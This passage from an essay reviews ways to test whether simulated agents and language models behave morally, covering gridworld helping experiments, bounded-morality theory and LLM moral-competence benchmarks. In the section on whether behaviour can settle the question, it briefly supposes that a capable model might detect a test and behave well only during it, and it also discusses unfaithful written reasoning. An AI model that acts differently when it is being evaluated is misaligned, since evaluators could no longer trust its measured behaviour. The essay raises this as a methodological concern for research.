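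They also repeated the baseline with two other language models, Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. Kin-focused agents dominated most often with all three models, in six, seven and five of eight runs, so the result is less likely to come from a peculiarity of GPT-5-mini. But all three models learned from human writing, so they may share assumptions about how a selfish person or a devoted parent behaves. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova's objection that models in a robustness test are rarely independent applies here too.

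The agents also inherit ideas about trust and kindness from people who already had morality. The simulation can help explain which moral dispositions would survive among agents with such ideas, but not how creatures without them could have acquired morality. Skyrms's agents are much less realistic, but they have no idea of fairness that could influence the result.

### When the moral problem gets larger

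Researchers can also keep the agents simple and give them a larger problem, with more people to consider and more consequences to foresee. The rescue robot already faced this difficulty, since looking twice as far ahead on the same computer would have halved the number of actions it could compare.

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, develop a general theory of this trade-off. They represent a moral situation as a network, in which the nodes are the people or other beings that matter and the links show who directly affects whom. Their main terms are:

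- Breadth is the number of nodes plus the number of links that the agent represents separately. An agent can reduce it by treating several people as one unit, but must then do the same thing to all of them.
- Depth is the number of steps ahead for which the agent works out the consequences.
- Moral value is the total welfare that an action leads to over time, with later welfare counting for less.
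- Regret is the moral value of the best possible action minus the moral value of the action chosen.

An invented example with three pupils shows how these fit together. Ana tells Ben unkind stories, and Ben, who is Cem's only friend, repeats them to Cem. Their teacher can suspend nobody, only Ana, or both Ana and Ben. Suspending both stops the stories at once but leaves Cem alone the following week. The table gives the pupils' total welfare. Next week counts half as much as this week, and after that everything returns to normal.

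| Who is suspended | This week | Next week | Moral value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | −4 | −4 | −4 − 2 = −6 |
| Only Ana | −2 | −1 | −2 − 0.5 = −2.5 |
| Ana and Ben | −1 | −4 | −1 − 2 = −3 |

1. The full picture has three people and two links, Ana–Ben and Ben–Cem, so its breadth is 5. A teacher who uses it and looks one week ahead suspends only Ana. The regret is zero.
2. A teacher with the same picture who considers only this week suspends both, because −1 is the best number in that column. The regret is −2.5 − (−3) = 0.5.
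3. A teacher who thinks of Ana and Ben as one unit, "the gossips", has a picture with two nodes and one link, so its breadth is 3. This teacher can suspend both or neither. The regret is again 0.5, however far ahead the teacher looks.

Kanwal and colleagues suggest a simple formula for the effort that thinking takes, α*b* + β*bH*ᵖ, where *b* is breadth and *H* is depth. With α, β and *p* all set to 1, the effort is *b*(1 + *H*). The first teacher's thinking then takes 5 × 2 = 10 units of effort, the second's takes 5 and the third's takes 6. A teacher limited to 6 units cannot combine the full picture with one week of foresight.

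The teacher could instead treat Ben and Cem as one unit and look one week ahead, which uses the same amount of resources (6). The teacher can still suspend only Ana, and does so with no regret as long as suspending Cem would make things worse. This fits Kanwal and colleagues' definition of moral progress as lower expected regret with the same resources. Their formula doesn't count the resources needed to work out which people to group together, although this may be the hardest part.

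Their own example has five users of a social network: two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. Sanctioning someone makes their views milder at first but causes resentment that spreads through the network. A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions the extremists and the connector, while one who looks ten steps ahead sanctions only the extremists, which is also the best choice in the long run. The two-step choice has a regret of about 0.32, roughly half the magnitude of the best option's value (−0.634).

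### Is there one value to approximate?

Kanwal and colleagues reinterpret ethical theories as ways of using limited resources. In their scheme, utilitarians consider many people and look a moderate distance ahead. Contractualists, who ask whether an action can be justified to each person affected, consider few people in more depth. Virtue ethicists rely on trained dispositions and do not look ahead. On this view, people with the same values may disagree because they simplify the situation differently.

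This plausibly explains some disagreements. The two mistaken teachers, for instance, have the same aim as the first. But the framework assumes there is one fixed moral value for everyone to approximate. Kanwal and colleagues say they are not defending any particular values, yet they define moral value as a sum of welfare over people, relationships and time, a definition many moral theories reject.

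Suppose one policy gives three people 9, 9 and 0 units of welfare, and another gives them 5 each. The totals are 18 and 15. A contractualist with unlimited time could still choose the second policy because the person with nothing would object to the first. The framework assigns this choice a regret of 3. That regret comes from a disagreement about what to calculate, so more computing power would not remove it.

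Even if everyone agreed on the value, calculating it might take too long. Computational complexity is the study of how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with its size. Stenseke's *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) applies it to problems posed by consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and finds that most of them become intractable in some way. Choosing between two actions at each of ten steps gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible plans, and thirty steps give more than a billion.

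Fair division is a simple moral idea that can quickly run into this problem. Skyrms's players can cut their cake anywhere, so equal shares are easy to find. Two heirs dividing thirty indivisible objects of different values must instead look for an equal split among 2²⁹, or about 537 million, ways to sort the objects into two piles. Clever methods often find an equal split quickly, but no known method is guaranteed to be fast for every list of objects.

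Following rules only sometimes avoids the problem. An agent can obey "do not say what you believe to be false" by checking only what it is about to say, but to obey "do nothing that will lead to someone's death", it has to search through the consequences just as a consequentialist does. An agent with virtues can decide quickly, but it has to acquire them first, and learning can also be computationally hard. Stenseke therefore sees a trade-off between making the best choice and choosing efficiently.

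A very simple moral agent, such as a program that chooses the highest combined score in a Prisoner's Dilemma, has only four outcomes to compare. If thirty people each choose between two moves, there are more than a billion outcomes, and if their payoffs depend on each other in complicated ways, the program will probably need a shortcut. It might consider only its neighbours, or follow a rule that usually works. Two programs with the same utilitarian goal but different shortcuts can treat the same person differently, so a researcher who wants to explain the programs' behaviour has to study the shortcuts as well as the goal.

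## Testing whether the behaviour is moral

A helpful behaviour can persist when the model is re-implemented, its assumptions are changed and its world is made richer, and still not be moral. An agent that keeps bringing food to another may do so because the other needs it, out of routine, or because it earns something for each delivery. The deliveries look the same in all three cases until the circumstances change.

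| Change | Helper moved by concern | Helper acting from habit | Helper working for reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other agent no longer needs food | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| The reward for deliveries ends | Continues | Continues | Stops |
| Helping becomes more costly | Continues up to a high cost | Continues | Stops when the cost exceeds the reward |

A real helper may be a mixture of these pure types. Psychologists have long used such changes to study motivation in animals. In one method, an animal has to respond 2, 4, 8 and then 16 times for successive rewards, and the point at which it gives up measures how much it wants the reward.

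### The tall agent and the desert

In *Doing the right thing for the right reason*, Mao, Reinecke and colleagues (2023) adapted this idea to learning agents. Their everyday example is someone who volunteers at a charity to impress a date. One could test the volunteer's motive by sending the date to work elsewhere or making the shifts longer.

Their gridworld has a tall agent and a short agent, and red and yellow fruit that grows on trees and shrubs. The tall agent can reach all the fruit and digest both kinds, but cannot tell the colours apart. The short agent can digest only yellow fruit. It cannot reach the trees, and only 30% of its attempts to pick from shrubs succeed. The researchers counted it as helping when the short agent tried and failed to get a yellow fruit, the tall agent picked that fruit and dropped it, and the short agent ate it.

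A desert without fruit separates the red patch from the yellow one. The tall agent cannot eat while it crosses, so a wider desert makes helping more costly. The tall agent's reward is

*r*′ = *r* − β max(*R* − *S*, 0)

Here *r* is the reward the tall agent gets from fruit at that moment, and *R* and *S* are the recent rewards of the tall and the short agent. At each step, the program calculates recent reward by multiplying the previous total by 0.975 and adding any new reward. The formula includes the "guilt" term that Hughes and colleagues used in Cleanup, but not the "envy" term. If *R* is 6 and *S* is 2, the penalty is 3 points when β is 0.75, 2 points when β is 0.5 and 1 point when β is 0.25. Mao and colleagues trained one tall agent with each of these values and called them A, B and C. The short agents were rewarded only for their own fruit.

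In training, the desert was 0, 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 15 squares wide. In the tests it was 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 20, so every width except 0 was new to the agents, and 16, 18 and 20 were wider than any in training. The agents' networks did not change during the tests, but their memory let them adapt to what they observed.

Agent A consistently helped more than agent B as the desert grew wider, and agent C stopped helping altogether once helping required a greater sacrifice. Agents with a stronger aversion to being ahead were therefore less sensitive to how much they had to sacrifice to help.

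### Why cost resistance is not enough

Mao and colleagues propose two criteria for saying that one agent behaves more morally than another. The first agent's morally relevant behaviour, such as helping, should be less sensitive to cost than the other's, and its morally neutral behaviour should still adapt to cost in the normal way. Without the second criterion, an agent that never adjusts to anything would appear highly moral.

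To illustrate the difference, suppose three agents can cross a desert either to help a partner or to fetch a slightly tastier fruit for themselves. The table gives invented figures for the share of opportunities each agent takes.

| Agent | Helps, narrow desert | Helps, wide desert | Fetches treat, narrow desert | Fetches treat, wide desert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 90% | 80% | 90% | 20% |
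| Emil | 90% | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Fay | 90% | 20% | 90% | 20% |

Dora and Emil help equally often, so a test of helping alone cannot distinguish them. But Dora gives up the treat when it is no longer worth the walk, while Emil keeps crossing for it. Emil probably helps only because he is inflexible. Fay responds to effort in both tasks and has no special commitment to helping.

Mao and colleagues tested only helping, which they say is not yet enough to conclude anything about the agents' moral cognition, because agent A may simply be inflexible. They think their agents probably would not notice or change their behaviour if the short agent were gone.

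An agent could pass both criteria and still be the third kind of helper, the mercenary. Suppose an agent with Dora's numbers earns 50 points for each delivery. It crosses the wide desert for its partner but not for the treat, because the delivery earns more points. The criteria measure how strongly an agent is motivated to help, and a mercenary can be very strongly motivated. To rule this out, a test has to remove the reward and check whether the agent still helps, as with the volunteer whose date goes elsewhere.

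The number of helping events per episode could fall as the crossing gets longer even if the agent is just as willing to help, because each delivery takes more time. This has little effect on comparisons of A, B and C at the same width, but it would affect a comparison between the slope for helping and the slope for a neutral task that takes a different amount of time.

β also does not directly measure concern. The following arithmetic uses the published formula but is not from the paper. Suppose the tall agent is ahead and eats a fruit worth 1 point. Its recent reward rises by 1, and this increase fades by 2.5% per step, so it adds up to 40 over time. If the agent stays ahead, even C, with its β of 0.25, loses 40 × 0.25 = 10 points in penalties. Unless future reward counts for very little, all three agents lose by getting ahead, so the formula alone does not explain why C stopped helping.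 C may not have finished learning, or it may have learned to eat less, which also closes the gap.

### Three problems with testing language models

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about kindness, and the tall agent was trained on none, so good answers from a language model are weaker evidence. In February 2026, Julia Haas, who had proposed moral gridworlds, and colleagues published *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* in Nature. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of one co-author's university, the roadmap distinguishes moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. It identifies three obstacles to testing for competence.

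The roadmap calls the first the facsimile problem. A model may reproduce patterns from its training data without understanding the issue, and that data probably includes the standard dilemmas and centuries of commentary on them. Haas and colleagues therefore recommend adversarial tests, with new cases in which the familiar pattern gives the wrong answer. One of their examples involves artificial insemination within a family. Moore and Gottlieb's lecture slides, *Moral evaluations*, present a similar case in two versions. A man is infertile, and his father offers to help the couple have a child. In the first version, the father insists on having sex with the man's wife and asks her to keep it secret. In the second, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone knows and consents. The child would be the husband's half-brother in both. A model that reacts to the resemblance to incest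 would condemn both versions for the same reason, while one that responds to the facts should at least distinguish the second, which involves no pressure or deceit.

The next obstacle is that many considerations bear on a moral question, and which ones matter depends on the context. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not when planning a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. Tests can look for positive evidence of competence by varying such details one at a time and checking that the answer changes when it should and not otherwise.

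A test needs both substitutions that should change the model's answer and substitutions that should not. Suppose it has ten of each. A model that always answers "wrong" is correct on the ten that should not change its answer, and a model that changes its answer after every edit is correct on the other ten. Both score 10 out of 20 without distinguishing relevant changes from irrelevant ones.

Irrelevant changes do affect real models' answers. The roadmap cites a study in which models gave different, and even opposite, answers depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could shift a model's moral judgements. They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral preferences do not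 hold.

The last obstacle is pluralism. Norms differ between cultures and between areas of life, and Haas and colleagues accept that no clever test can remove this difficulty. They suggest that developing evaluations for particular cultures may take a joint global effort. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related difficulty, which is that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint. If a model gives different advice about a family quarrel in Lagos and in Oslo, it may therefore be following local norms or telling each person what they want to hear.

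Models' moral judgements may also vary less than those of the people they advise. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on real dilemmas and found that the models agreed with people when most people agreed with each other, but failed to capture the range of opinion when people were divided. The models also relied on a narrower set of values than people did.

Joshua May, the co-author UAB Reporter interviewed, does not believe current systems have moral competence but thinks future ones might. A student quoted in Moore and Gottlieb's slides asks whether humans could prove their own competence by the same standard, and many could not. People also give different answers when a question is reworded, and most of them learned their moral views from others. The tests can still be useful, but researchers should also give them to people before deciding what counts as a pass.

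### Noticing what matters

Most moral test cases come with the hard part already done. A sentence such as "Tom steals medicine to save his wife" contains two morally important facts and nothing else. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested whether models can find the important facts for themselves, an ability they call moral sensitivity. They asked six language models and members of the public to do five things with each case:

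- identify the morally relevant features;
- weigh their importance;
- say why each one matters;
- combine the reasons into an overall judgement;
- name any further information they would need.

Nearly 600 people then compared pairs of answers in each of two experiments. The first used 12 cases from published research, and the second used 12 new ones with moral language removed and irrelevant details mixed in with the relevant facts. The table shows how often a model's answer would beat the human answer at identifying relevant features. The percentages are converted from the paper's statistical estimates, and 50% would be a tie.

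| Model | Published cases | New, noisy cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five tasks with the published cases. With the noisy cases, three models did worse at finding the relevant features, and two of these also did worse at weighing them. None did significantly worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

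Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal, but it is modest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from winning slightly more than half of its comparisons to about two fifths. The comparison also favoured people, because the researchers chose the best of several human answers to each case but took each model's first answer. They had GPT-4o edit the new cases, which may have helped GPT-4o.

Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment and did no better than other people. This might mean that ordinary people are good at moral reasoning, or that the judges, who were not philosophers, could not recognise better answers. The second possibility would affect every result in the table, since the judges' preferences are the only measure of quality.

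A later study from the same group, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026), reaches a more optimistic conclusion without human judges. The researchers generated 1,000 cases and added three kinds of noise: emotional stories, irrelevant details and unrelated chat histories. They asked eight newer models to list the morally relevant features of each case with and without the noise, then used a program to measure how similar in meaning the two lists were. The noise often changed how many features the models listed, but the content stayed similar enough to pass the researchers' threshold.

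This method avoids using one language model to grade another, but a confirmatory test needs more than stability, because a model that overlooks the same important fact every time is perfectly stable. The researchers rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on the clean cases. The similarity measure may also miss moral differences. "She agreed to the operation" and "she never agreed to the operation" share most of their words, but the difference between them could decide the case.

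### Reasons as well as verdicts

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. In all but one, researchers asked the models for verdicts. Researchers gave much less attention to everything else.

| What the papers tested or used | Papers out of 69 |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a "correct" answer | 52 |
| Justifications for the verdict | 33 |
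| Consistency across similar cases | 28 |
| Quality of the reasoning | 27 |
| Ability to pick out or weigh relevant features | 23 |
| Whether verdicts fall within a reasonable range | 10 |
| Recognising that more information is needed | 3 |

Snoswell and colleagues object to comparing a model's answers with a single correct one, because reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions. They would rather test whether the model is reasonable. A reasonable model must give verdicts within an acceptable range, be able to support them with adequate reasons, treat similar cases alike, and make only understandable mistakes. None of the 69 papers tested whether a model's stated justification was what led to its verdict. Without such a test, we can't rule out that the model copied the justification, like the verdict, from elsewhere.

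Judging the reasoning instead of the verdict has its own difficulties. For the benchmark in *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), experts listed the points that a good analysis of each dilemma should include. Strong models covered only about 60–75% of them. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) asked models to write the lists instead, and those by three leading models covered 84–89% of the experts' content. They also found that 44% of the experts' points were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. After two language models rewrote these points, the tested models' average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

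The low scores were therefore partly due to how the experts had worded the criteria. But the new scores hardly distinguish between models. The very small Gemma 3 4B gets 89.0, and the far larger GPT-5.4 gets 89.9. Either moral analysis needs little ability, or the revised criteria are too easy. Zhu and Lazar point out that nobody has scored human answers to the same dilemmas, so even 60% might be better than most people would do. They also say that their results do not settle whether models judge for the right sort of reasons.

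### Can behaviour settle the question?

Some critics would say that no test of this kind could show that an agent's behaviour is moral, because another agent could do the same thing for a different reason. The two small networks that gave the same answers about Jack and Jill are an example, and a program with a stored answer to every test question would be an extreme case. A capable model might also detect a test and behave well only during it.

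Mao and colleagues reply that people judge each other's intentions by behaviour too, since they have no other evidence. This is true, but people also use a lot of background knowledge to interpret that behaviour. I know that other people have bodies and childhoods much like mine, so when a stranger winces at someone's injury, sympathy is a likely explanation. A language model that writes "how awful" has a very different history, so imitation is a much more likely explanation for it than for the stranger.

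Behaviour can still count as evidence when the rival explanations predict different behaviour. Suppose a researcher thinks concern and inflexibility are equally likely to explain why an agent helps. In this invented example, a caring agent would pass a certain test 90% of the time and an inflexible one 30%. If the agent passes, the probability of concern rises from 50% to 75%, and passing a second, independent test of the same strength raises it to 90%. But if both kinds of agent were equally likely to pass, any number of passes would leave the probability at 50%. Famous dilemmas have this problem as tests of language models, because imitation and understanding both predict good answers.

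The critics are right that behaviour cannot rule out every possible rival explanation, but researchers usually need to rule out only the plausible ones, such as habit, reward and memorised answers. Each of these leads to predictions that can fail. Behaviour is even better at showing that a model lacks moral competence. If a model changes its verdict when the options have new labels, it was not basing that verdict on moral considerations alone.

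The definition of competence sets a harder limit on what these tests can show. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that if competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models do not have it. No score on a written test would show that a model had acquired these. If moral agency also requires consciousness, the tests described here do not address that.

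### Looking inside the agent

Researchers can inspect what produces a small model's behaviour, which can correct a misreading of it. Tennant and colleagues' norm-following learner seems to forgive selfish partners, but its value estimates for forgiving and not forgiving them are equal, so the program has to break the tie. Watching more rounds of the same game would never reveal that tie.

Altering an agent's internals can show which of two signals it is using. Suppose a helper is trained in a world where a bell rings whenever its partner needs food. Its network contains one number that tracks the partner's need and another that tracks the bell. A researcher sets only the first number to zero. If the helper stops helping, its behaviour depended on the need. If it continues, the bell was probably enough. Reading the numbers without changing them would not show which signal the helper uses,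 because the network may contain information that it never uses. The researcher should also set an unrelated number to zero, to check that the helper does not stop after any interference.

An experimenter could get the same answer from behaviour by ringing the bell when the partner has plenty of food, but someone who does not know about the bell would not think to do this. Internal evidence therefore helps researchers choose behavioural tests as well as interpret them.

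Researchers could base such a test on the tall agent's reward, which penalises it for being ahead but contains no term for the short agent's needs. If the short agent has recently eaten slightly more than the tall one but cannot reach its next fruit, the penalty is zero. The reward then gives the tall agent no immediate reason to help, whereas concern for the short agent would. However, the reward shaped the network only during training, and the network may have learned something simpler, such as picking fruit wherever the short agent has just failed. Mao and colleagues designed the smoothed rewards so that the agents could observe them. Researchers could therefore give the tall agent a false reading in which the short agent is ahead, while changing nothing else. If the tall agent stopped helping, this would show that its behaviour depended on the gap in rewards.

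Larger networks are much harder to interpret. Mao and colleagues observe that full access to a modern system's weights and activity does not make its decisions easy to interpret. No unit is labelled "partner's need", and information about that need may be spread over thousands of units.

Language models write out their reasoning, which is easier to read but may not be what produces the answer. Snoswell and colleagues want research on moral reasoning to draw on existing work about whether written reasoning is faithful. One way to check is to alter the reasoning. Suppose a model writes that a nurse should tell a patient the truth because the patient asked for it, and then gives its verdict. A researcher changes the sentence to say that the patient asked not to know, and lets the model continue. If the verdict and the model's confidence in it stay exactly the same, the patient's request was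 probably not the reason for the verdict.

Even a successful experiment of this kind shows only what the behaviour depends on. A thermostat's behaviour depends on how cold a room is, but nobody thinks it cares about the people inside. To look like concern, the helper's response to need would have to extend well beyond one kind of delivery. The helper should find another way to feed its partner when the usual one fails, respond to injury as well as hunger, and pass up a chance to profit from its partner's weakness. If the same internal signal drove all of these behaviours, even in situations unlike any in training, "concern" would be a reasonable name for its role.
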